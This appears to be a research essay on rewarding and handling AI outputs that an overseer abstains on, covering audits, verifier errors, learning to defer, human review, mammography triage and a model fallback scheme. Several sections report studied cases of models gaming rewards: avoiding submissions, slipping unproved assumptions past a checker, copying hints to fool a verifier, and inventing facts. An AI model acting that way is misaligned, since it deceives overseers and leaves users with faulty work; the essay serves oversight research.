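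These are all false certifications of the intended task, not abstentions. The clearest case of avoiding a verdict in the study by Ma and colleagues occurred when a model was trained without the penalty of −1.5. Most submissions early in training earned close to nothing, so the model lost almost nothing by not submitting, and the share of episodes with no submission rose over the first twenty training steps. Ma and colleagues give no figures for this rise, but it is a direct observation of a model learning from its reward to avoid judgment.

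### Whether anything corrects it later

The penalty for not submitting solved that problem. On three other benchmarks, the untrained model submitted nothing in 2% to 13% of episodes, and the trained models always submitted something. The fourth premise was therefore false here, but Ma and colleagues had an easy case. The training program could detect a missing submission, and nobody had to work out whether it would have been any good. When an overseer abstains on a finished output, a penalty would also punish sound work that is hard to judge, so the right reward is harder to design.

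More training against the same verifier is unlikely to help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers, with a weak model as the judge. Early in training, a panel of stronger judges rejected about 39% of the weak judge's new approvals, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. On a separate medical benchmark, performance peaked at step 200 and then declined, while models trained with a stronger judge kept improving. The weak judge's mistakes were false approvals, but the same reasoning should apply to abstentions, since a reward that favours them does so at every step.

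Audits could correct routing if they covered outputs that the overseer never judged. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares designs in which a strong verifier rechecks some of the outputs that a weak one accepted during training, and a caught fault loses its reward. This makes sense when the concern is false approval. But if a developer audits only certified outputs, the audit will miss a faulty output that the overseer never judged. A random audit of the remainder could find it, but would affect training only if the developer lowered the reward for the faults it found.

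### Difficulty, habit or intention

A high fault rate in the remainder is not by itself evidence of routing. Hard tasks produce more faults and are also harder to judge, so faults collect in the remainder even if the system has nothing to gain from avoiding judgment. Difficulty also affects verdicts other than abstention. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a verifier that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

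If a system does route around verdicts, it may have learned a habit from its reward, as a model might learn to write long plans because they earned more. Such a habit requires no idea of an overseer. Or the system may represent the overseer and choose an output because it expects that output to escape a verdict. A habit should stay close to what training rewarded, while a system that aims to escape verdicts could find new ways to do so. Three tests would help tell these explanations apart.

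| Test | Difficulty alone | Learned habit | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same tasks to the system before and after training | Little shift of faults into the remainder | Shift | Shift |
| Train copies that differ only in the reward for abstentions | No difference between copies | More routing where abstentions pay more | Possibly no difference |
| Tell the system that the overseer can now judge something it used to miss | No change | Little change at first | Move to another blind spot |

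The first test holds the tasks fixed, but training can make outputs harder to judge even when it doesn't reward that. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A shift after training might therefore only mean that the system had become better at producing plausible work.

The second test avoids this problem because both copies learn the task and only one gains from abstentions. Bottman and Oblomkov used this design, with an unchecked claim in place of an abstention. A developer would have to audit about 430 outputs from each copy's remainder to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a fault rate of 12.3% in one from 19.2% in the other, at the 5% significance level. The developer should also compare the number of faults in each remainder, because a copy that routes sound work there along with faulty work could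 leave the fault rate unchanged.

There is much less evidence about intention. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activations before the reward had changed its behaviour, then applied it unchanged to ten copies that had ended up bluffing on logic puzzles. It still distinguished true from false cases well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models still had the information needed to answer correctly. But models that had merely formed a habit of giving the higher-reward answer would also retain that information, so the result does not show that these models were trying to avoid the check.

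One episode from Ma and colleagues is more suggestive. The model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy. It then added an unproved assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved. After the integrity check penalised this, the model considered in its written reasoning whether a differently worded assumption would get through. It was clearly reasoning about how to pass a check, but this was a single task with no honest complete solution. Written reasoning is also fragile evidence, since models can learn to hide such thoughts if developers penalise them.

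The third test looks at how the system behaves when the overseer's blind spot changes. Suppose an overseer has always abstained on plans longer than eight actions, and the system has come to write long plans for doubtful work. The developer then tells the system that the overseer can now judge long plans but cannot read attachments. A system acting from habit would probably keep writing long plans, while one that aimed to avoid judgment might move the doubtful parts into attachments, even though training had never rewarded this. The announced blind spot has to be new to the system, because if similar announcements had been common in training, the system could have learned to respond to them by habit too.

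## How to reward work the overseer will not judge

A developer who trains an AI system on an overseer's verdicts has to choose a reward for outputs on which the overseer abstains. If the reward is too high, the system can gain by making faulty work hard to judge. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a model learned to submit nothing when doing so barely reduced its reward. But setting the reward too low penalizes the system for useful work that is hard to check.

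### Five ways to treat an abstention

Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 for a certified output, 0 for a rejected one and 0.3 when the overseer abstains. The overseer certifies 2% of the faulty outputs it can assess and rejects the rest. The system's average reward for a faulty output is then 0.02 if the overseer can assess it, and 0.3 if the system makes it too obscure to judge.

The reward also affects sound work. Suppose the system can fix a bug thoroughly or quickly. A thorough fix always works, but the overseer certifies only 40% of thorough fixes and abstains on the rest. Quick fixes work half the time and always get a verdict. If the overseer certifies every quick fix that works, quick fixes earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51 on average. The table shows what hidden faults and thorough fixes earn under five treatments.

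| Treatment of an abstention | Hidden fault | Thorough fix |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reward of 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reward of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Left out of training | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Reward of 0.3, with a random 22% audited | 0.01 | 0.67 |

In the last row, an audited output earns 1 if it is sound and −1 if it is faulty, instead of the 0.3.

The developer wants hidden faults to earn no more than 0.02 and thorough fixes to earn more than 0.51. No fixed reward for abstentions achieves both, because the first goal requires a reward of at most 0.02 and the second requires one above 0.18. A reward of zero teaches the system to prefer quick fixes, which fail half the time, and a penalty strengthens that preference. A penalty makes more sense when the system could easily have avoided the abstention, for example by attaching a missing file. Audits can meet both goals because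 they allow sound and faulty work to earn different amounts when the overseer abstains.

Leaving abstentions out of training can be the option that rewards them most. Many training methods compare each output's reward with an average and make the outputs above it more likely. An omitted output isn't pushed in either direction, as if it had earned the average. In the thousand-output example, 600 of the 650 judged outputs earned 1, so leaving out an abstention is like giving it a reward of 0.92. GRPO averages over answers to the same task, so its implied reward would be lower on tasks where most judged answers fail.

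### Lessons from models that can withhold answers

Researchers have tested similar rewards on models that may answer "I don't know". The developer has an answer key in these experiments, so the main choice is how much to reward withholding. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for withholding. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward for answering is 2*p* − 1. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, withholding therefore gets a higher average reward than answering whenever *p* is below 50%.

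Models withhold more answers when the reward for withholding is higher. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), withholding received the same reward as a right answer. A model that had rarely withheld answers then did so on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another, apparently when it was unsure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for withholding could reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

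A fixed reward can also stop a model from learning. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse", in which a model withholds every answer in a group. All the attempts then earn the same reward, so a method that compares answers within a group has nothing to learn from. The same would happen if an overseer abstained on all of a system's attempts at a task, though a random audit could make the rewards differ. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward for withholding when a model does it too often. A developer could similarly lower the reward for work the overseer abstains on as the uncertified remainder grows, but this would affect sound and faulty work alike.

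Models can learn to avoid checkable answers even when no one has set out to reward this. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against two learned reward models, neither of which checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in at least 97% of tests. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and models trained on it mostly stopped answering factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. One such model left 98% of these questions unanswered, up from 21%.

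### How many abstentions to audit

Let *A* be the reward for an abstention, *L* the penalty for an audited fault and *f* the chance that the overseer certifies a fault it can assess. If the developer audits a share *a* of abstentions, hiding a fault stops paying when

(1 − *a*) × *A* − *a* × *L* ≤ *f*, or equivalently *a* ≥ (*A* − *f*) / (*A* + *L*).

With a penalty of 1, the developer has to audit 0.28/1.3, or about 22%, of abstentions. With a penalty of 5, about 5% is enough. If an audited fault receives no reward and no penalty, the share rises to 93%. In the thousand-output example, which has 350 abstentions a day, penalties of 1 and 5 would require about 75 and 19 audits a day.

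*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a condition of the same form that also includes the effort of producing a misleading explanation. (Extra effort should make misreporting less attractive and so reduce the auditing needed, but the paper's final inequality has the opposite sign.)

If auditors miss a fifth of the faults, and each missed fault earns 1, the required audit share with a penalty of 1 rises from 22% to 31%. Auditors may also condemn sound work, which matters more when penalties are large. If they condemn one sound output in ten, an audited sound output earns an average of 0.8 with a penalty of 1, 0.4 with a penalty of 5, and -0.1 with a penalty of 10.

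A system in training learns only from the penalties it receives, so rare, heavy penalties may not deter as well as frequent, light ones, even though the formula implies that they do. If the overseer abstains on all eight answers in a group, auditing 5% of abstentions leaves about two thirds of such groups unaudited, while auditing 22% leaves about one in seven unaudited.

Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing some outputs during training, replacing the flawed reward for those outputs with a more reliable one, and penalizing the model for any large gap between the two. When they kept the audit probability times the penalty constant, raising the probability from 2% to 20% increased the model's win rate with independent AI judges by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with large penalties were barely better than no audits. Deterrence may not explain the whole difference, because frequent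 audits also correct the flawed reward more often.

Random audits worked as well, per audit, as audits of suspicious outputs. When Wang and colleagues audited every output above a suspicion threshold, they found slightly more outputs than expected just below it, which may be an early sign of evasion. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a more obvious loophole. A model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, and the auditor concentrates on the factors reported as important. The model can avoid the audits by reporting that no factor was important. A minimum audit rate that does not depend on the report closes the loophole. A minimum rate would also help with abstentions if the developer otherwise chose audits by something the system controls, such as its stated confidence.

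The developer also has to fix the audit rate in advance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses the "paradox of penalties", which arises when an auditor decides freely whether to audit. Suppose the auditor loses 1 by auditing and gains 10 by catching a fault. Auditing is then worthwhile only if at least a tenth of abstentions are faulty, so in equilibrium exactly a tenth are, whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 would only let the auditor cut the audit rate from 22% to 5%. If the developer fixed the rate at 22%, the heavier penalty would be a stronger deterrent.

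### When only part of the work is measurable

Economists have long studied what happens when pay depends only on work that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

Their formal model includes a building contractor who divides attention between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner cannot. The contractor's effort depends only on total attention, and the contractor will do some work without a bonus. The job is worthless without care. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor stops taking care. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage.

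In less extreme cases, some bonus is worthwhile. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for a unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*,

where *B*₁ is the value of another unit of measured work, *B*₂ the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and *d* the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 1.5 and *d* is 0.6, the best bonus is only 0.1. If the two kinds of work help each other, *d* is negative and the best bonus is above 1.

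For an AI system, the measured work is the output the overseer can judge. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the model to AI and concluded that designers should sometimes not reward a result that they can easily measure. The closest equivalent of a fixed wage is to stop training on the overseer's verdicts for some kinds of task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor takes care without a bonus, but an AI system will do so only if its other training has taught it to.

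*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models a system whose priorities come partly from its evaluation and partly from the developer's real goals. Suppose two parts of a task are equally valuable, but the developer evaluates only one, and the evaluation accounts for 80% of the system's priorities. The evaluated part then has a weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the other has a weight of 0.2. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system puts 96% of its effort into the evaluated part, although an even split would be best.

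Wang and Huang conclude that any limited evaluation causes neglect of the work it leaves out, but they assume that every part of a task competes for a fixed amount of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for work that helps with both the judged and unjudged parts. Clear code structure, for example, might make a program both easier to judge and less likely to fail.

### Training for work that is easy to check

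A developer can also reduce abstentions by rewarding the system for work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school maths problems. When they rewarded a large model only for correct final answers, its accuracy rose but its solutions became hard to follow. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

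They then trained the model in a game with a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The large model then earned rewards in two roles, as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately.

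The helpful prover was correct on about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax". They suggest they may have overestimated it, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks and other tasks into separate jobs. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) similarly train one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answers. Accuracy on test problems was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% after rewriting. A model trained in a version of the original prover-verifier game scored 22.3%, but it had no separate space to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and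 Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Both experiments used an answer key during training. For tasks without one, the developer would have to hope that the model still writes checkable solutions. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists further tests of prover-verifier games among its research priorities.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

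Even when every output gets a verdict, the reward can rise while the work gets worse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which an automated verifier accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that it accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones.

Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *h* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward is *p*, while the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *h*). If *p* rises from 60% to 70% while *h* rises from 10% to 30%, the reward improves but correctness falls from 54% to 49%. For small changes, correctness falls whenever

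*p* × (increase in *h*) > (1 − *h*) × (increase in *p*).

The reward does not favour correct answers over accepted errors. As these errors become more common among accepted answers, they contribute more to each training update. An update that makes correct answers more likely can raise the likelihood of errors even more, for instance by teaching a format that both share. In simulations, correctness fell throughout when half the accepted answers were wrong at the start, but correctness and reward both rose when only a tenth were wrong.

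The training record cannot reliably show whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. If the same verifier gives the same rewards in two situations, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and updates. A monitor with access only to this record must therefore raise an alarm in both situations or in neither.

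Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help, because for any guess about which ones they are, the same record could have come from a situation in which those answers are correct and others are wrong. A change to training that removes errors in one situation would remove correct answers in the other. These are worst-case results, and a monitor that knows more about the task may do better.

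Some verifiers' mistakes do little harm. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to incorrect rewards, but it does not examine which errors cause which outcomes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that developers can predict the type of failure before training by auditing the verifier and running a short pilot to see how often the reward reaches its maximum.

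### Using audits to correct the training

Moya and colleagues use random audits of accepted answers to supply the missing information. From the errors they find, they estimate which change to the model would make accepted errors more likely, then adjust the model in the opposite direction. If they audit only a quarter of accepted answers, they count each error four times to account for errors in the answers they did not audit.

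The push against accepted errors could also suppress correct answers that resemble them. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If that rate stays the same and accepted errors become rarer, accepted correct answers must become more common. The formal guarantee assumes that audits cover all the accepted errors and that training takes infinitely small steps, so they also tested the method on a language model.

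The model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair of the answer. Each prompt included a hint in which that pair was correct but the rest was wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The table shows results on test prompts after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Share of accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
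|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | – | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time, and its acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers was enough to reverse this, and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 292.6 under full auditing. With a simpler correction that did not hold the acceptance rate steady, the model reached similar final results but learned more slowly. After five rounds with full auditing, it answered 65.6% of a separate set of prompts correctly, compared with 85.0% under the main method.

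The task was unusually well suited to audits because one shortcut probably caused nearly all the errors. Auditing an error therefore trained the model to avoid that same shortcut each time. Faults with many different causes would probably require far more audits.

This verifier never abstains, so the results do not directly cover abstentions. The argument about the training record carries over easily. If sound and faulty outputs earn the same reward when the overseer abstains, the record is the same whichever of them are faulty.

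The correction is harder to transfer because its guarantee depends on the verifier accepting every correct answer, and an overseer that abstains does not. If the correction used only certified outputs, the system might replace 10 falsely certified outputs with sound ones but produce 30 fewer sound outputs that are hard to check. Fewer certificates would be false, but the system would produce 20 fewer sound outputs in total. Moya and colleagues describe the same problem for verifiers that reject some correct answers. To detect this loss, the developer would also have to audit abstentions and give each one some chance of being selected, because a fault that could never be audited would never affect the correction.

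## What a deployer can do with uncertified outputs

Better training may reduce the number of outputs an overseer cannot judge, but the deployer in the thousand-output example still has to handle 350 of them every day. The deployer can withhold them, have a weaker system redo the work, send them to another verifier or a person, release them with restrictions or a warning, or release them unchanged.

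### The options compared

In the table's scenario, the deployer discards the 50 rejected outputs and releases the 600 certified ones, 12 of them faulty. Human reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the remaining outputs and reject 5% of the sound ones. A weaker system gets 20% of the same tasks wrong, and the overseer certifies half of its answers, 4 of them faulty.

| Treatment of the remainder | Faulty outputs that reach users | Sound outputs lost | Reviews a day |
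|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Release with restrictions or a warning | 55 (43 of them restricted) | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker system, all answers released | 82 | 27 | 0 |
| Weaker system, only certified answers released | 16 | 136 | 0 |
| Human review | 25 | 15 | 350 |
| Withhold | 12 | 307 | 0 |

Withholding the remainder is better than releasing it unchanged if a fault does more than about seven times as much harm as losing a sound output. Human review catches 30 faults, about one for every 12 reviews. If a review takes ten minutes, the deployer needs more than seven full-time reviewers.

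Withholding an output is safe only if doing nothing is safe. That is often the case with a draft memo, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state. Withholding also fails if users can resubmit slightly different versions until one passes. The overseer certified 12 of the 100 faulty outputs. If each new version of a faulty output had an independent 12% chance of certification, at least one of five versions would be certified 47% of the time.

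A weaker system is a poor substitute when the deployer is worried about ordinary mistakes, because the uncertified remainder probably contains many of the hardest tasks. In the table, releasing all of the weaker system's answers is worse than releasing the original outputs. A weaker system becomes useful if its answers are easier to check or its mistakes do less damage.

Restrictions work when the harm depends on a power that the deployer can remove. The deployer can run code on a test server first, or hold an email as a draft. If restrictions prevented four fifths of the harm, the 43 restricted faults would do about as much damage as 9 unrestricted ones. But a wrong dosage in a report is dangerous wherever someone reads it. A warning only helps if the reader acts on it, and in this example 88% of the outputs with a warning would be sound, so readers might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

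Releasing the remainder unchanged is reasonable when faults are easy to reverse or when users check everything anyway. Otherwise, doing so loses the protection that abstaining was supposed to provide.

Another automated verifier costs less than a person and need not be better overall. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested this with the Tribunal, the multi-model procedure that abstains on about half of all claims. Alone, the Tribunal was right on 153 to 164 of 300 claims, even though an abstention counted as right when the evidence was insufficient. When a small single judge decided the claims the Tribunal abstained on, the two together were right on 195, compared with 186 for the judge alone. However, asking the judge five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196 at a similar cost.

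### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the loss from an abstention as fixed. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that someone usually still has to decide the case, and that this person is better at some cases than others. They propose "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to pass a case on by taking the next decision-maker's errors into account. Let *s* be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it decides. The loss on each case is then

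- with a fixed penalty γ for passing: (1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × γ
- in learning to defer: (1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (next decision-maker's loss).

The two are equivalent if the next decision-maker's loss is the same on every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide these cases itself despite its uncertainty. The model should also pass cases to the doctor more often when they involve illnesses the doctor knows well.

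The same reasoning gives an overseer a different threshold for each kind of output. Let *p* be the chance that an output is faulty, *F* the loss from releasing a fault, *R* the cost of a review and *d* the chance that the reviewer would catch a fault in this kind of output. Releasing without review has an expected loss of *p* × *F*, while review has one of *R* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *F*. Skipping the review is therefore better when

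*p* < *R* / (*d* × *F*).

With *F* = 100 and *R* = 2, the limit is 2% for a perfect reviewer, 2.9% for one who catches 70% of faults and 20% for one who catches 10%. These figures ignore sound work that the reviewer rejects, which would raise the limit slightly.

A limit of 20% means that this reviewer would not help enough with an output that has a 15% chance of a fault to justify the review. It does not mean that the output is safe to release. If withholding a sound output counts as a loss of 5, the expected loss is 15 if the deployer releases the output, 15.5 if the reviewer checks it and 4.25 if the deployer withholds it. When reviewers are weak on a certain kind of output, withholding it may be the best option.

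To learn such a rule, a developer needs records of how the next decision-maker handles the relevant cases. Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-makers in their experiments because real records were hard to get. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) later developed a statistically consistent training objective, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best combination of deciding and deferring. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, object that methods like these assume people will judge a deferred case as they would any other.

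### People who see only the hard cases

Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption on photographs from wildlife cameras. Software decided whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred to a person on the roughly 1% where its score suggested that a person would do better. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time in the data used to set up the system. But when 198 online participants judged a sample of the deferred photographs without any information about the software, they were right only 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison with the volunteers is rough because the participants were different people and the researchers chose the sample so that the software was wrong on half of it. Even so, a deployer who expected accuracy near 96% on the deferred photographs would have greatly overestimated it.

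The researchers also varied what participants saw with each photograph. The last two figures in the table follow from averages that they report.

| Information shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the software | 58.4% |
| That the software had deferred | 61.9% |
| The software's own answer | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

People and software tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the software's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the software had judged correctly and 50.5% of those it had misjudged. When they saw the software's wrong answer, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, below chance. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated harder when they knew the software had deferred. If so, the benefit may fade in a job where every case is deferred.

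An overseer could likewise tell reviewers that it abstained without revealing which way it was leaning. But it cannot hide the AI system's output, because reviewers have to judge it. This can be a problem if they know that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after questioning a language model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four.

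Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer. Of the 192 times the model's answer was wrong, they got the right answer 72 times, or 37.5%. In 20 of those conversations, the model had switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from what the model told them. If the deployer's reviewers caught 37.5% of faults instead of 70%, 39 faulty outputs a day would reach users instead of 25.

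Offering a bonus made no significant difference. Reading the model's arguments for both answers first did not improve overall accuracy, though it helped when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched the questions online became more confident in the system's answers even when those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. They suspect that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. As models improve, people will know better than the model on fewer questions, and a reviewer who follows this strategy will approve almost everything. The researchers caution that their results cover only simple forms of assistance. The participants also lacked specialist knowledge, so trained reviewers with more time should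 do better.

### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the vast majority show no cancer. Software could instead clear the lowest-risk images by itself and leave the rest to radiologists. A cleared mammogram is like a certified output, and a cancer in a cleared mammogram is a false certification. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such schemes, found that they removed between 20% and 70% of exams from human reading. In some schemes, the software also automatically recalled the women with the highest scores for further tests.

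A study in Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026, compared this approach with ordinary double reading among 31,301 women. Two radiologists, aided by the software, read every exam it had not cleared. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the share of women recalled rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

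Despite the higher detection rate, automatic clearing may still miss some cancers. The radiologists in the new scheme had help from the software, unlike those in ordinary double reading, so the extra cancers they found in the remainder could outweigh those missed among the cleared exams. They also read a different mix of exams and recalled about 15% of the women, roughly three times the usual share, so experience with ordinary screening may be a poor guide to how well they judge this mix.

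A study of 30,724 past exams in Norway gives a more direct estimate of the cancers missed. Yao and Chae (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that a similar scheme could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If screening normally finds cancer in 6 of every 1,000 women, that is one missed cancer for about every 6,000 women screened. The precision of the cleared exams would be above 99.9%, but clearing every woman without looking would already be right 99.4% of the time.

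The strongest evidence comes from a more cautious scheme, in which one radiologist still reads the low-risk exams and the software never clears anyone alone. In the Swedish MASAI trial, described in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), researchers randomly assigned women to this scheme or to ordinary double reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading and 29% more cancers found with the software. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is reassuring because interval cancers include some that the screening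 missed. The trial provides little evidence about exams that no radiologist reads.

Software can also select cases that people have already cleared for another human review. In the study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a panel of senior readers re-examined mammograms that radiologists had passed but the software would have recalled. The panel saw the areas the software had marked and decided whether to recall each woman. The marks showed the readers where to look but also revealed the software's prediction, and seeing a model's prediction made people less accurate in the experiment by Bondi and colleagues.

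Double reading adds to the strain on radiology services during a global shortage of radiologists, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Clearing exams automatically may save less time than the workload figures suggest, because the remaining exams probably take longer than average to read. England began a trial in November 2026 that will include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). But the Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) states that the software used in Córdoba has not been cleared by regulators to rule out cancer without a radiologist.

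### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a weaker model as the fallback. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user receives a notice. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback.

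Because the main concern here was misuse, a weaker model is a better fallback than it was in the thousand-output example. It gives less help to someone planning a cyberattack, while an honest user still gets an answer. But the fallback has to be weak in the relevant area. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports benchmark runs of Fable 5.1, a later model, in which Opus 4.8 took over flagged cybersecurity tasks and the newer Opus 5 took over biology tasks. The same announcement gives some idea of how much the fallback reduces performance for users. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding test, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%.

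*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic's classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, and says that this margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Under Chow's rule, blocking such requests is the right choice when a single error could be catastrophic. A stricter classifier that Anthropic added later in June flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

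The fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, but its frequency varied widely between users. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A biologist would therefore have met the fallback constantly, though most customers may never have noticed it. Anthropic vetted professional users and gave approved ones access to a version with fewer restrictions. Vetting supplies information that the request does not contain, since a researcher and an attacker may ask the same question.

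The fallback also relied on users knowing about it. Willison (2026) reports in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and dropped the policy after researchers protested. Users who don't know that an answer was weakened have no reason to check it or ask elsewhere, as they could if they knew a weaker model had answered.

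### When the remainder piles up

Suppose the deployer's reviewers can handle 300 outputs a day and the overseer abstains on 350. After 20 working days, 1,000 outputs are waiting. Users complain about delays, reviewers hurry, and it becomes tempting to lower the threshold for certification. Releasing unreviewed outputs automatically after a deadline can have the same effect as lowering the threshold, without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

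Suppose the deployer lowers the threshold enough to certify another 100 outputs a day, 6 of them faulty. Precision falls only from 98% to 97.4%, which few people would notice, although the newly certified outputs are three times as likely to be faulty as those already certified. The reviewers now receive 250 outputs, 37 of them faulty. If they still catch 70% of the faulty ones, about 29 faulty outputs reach users each day instead of 25.

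Lowering the threshold can nevertheless be the right decision. If reviewers rushing through 350 outputs catch only half of the faults, about 34 faulty outputs reach users. If they instead have 250 outputs and enough time to catch 70% of the faults, that number falls to 29, even with the extra false certifications. The survey of developers by Newman and colleagues suggests that rushed review is a realistic concern. To know whether lowering the threshold would help, the deployer has to measure how well reviewers do at different workloads.

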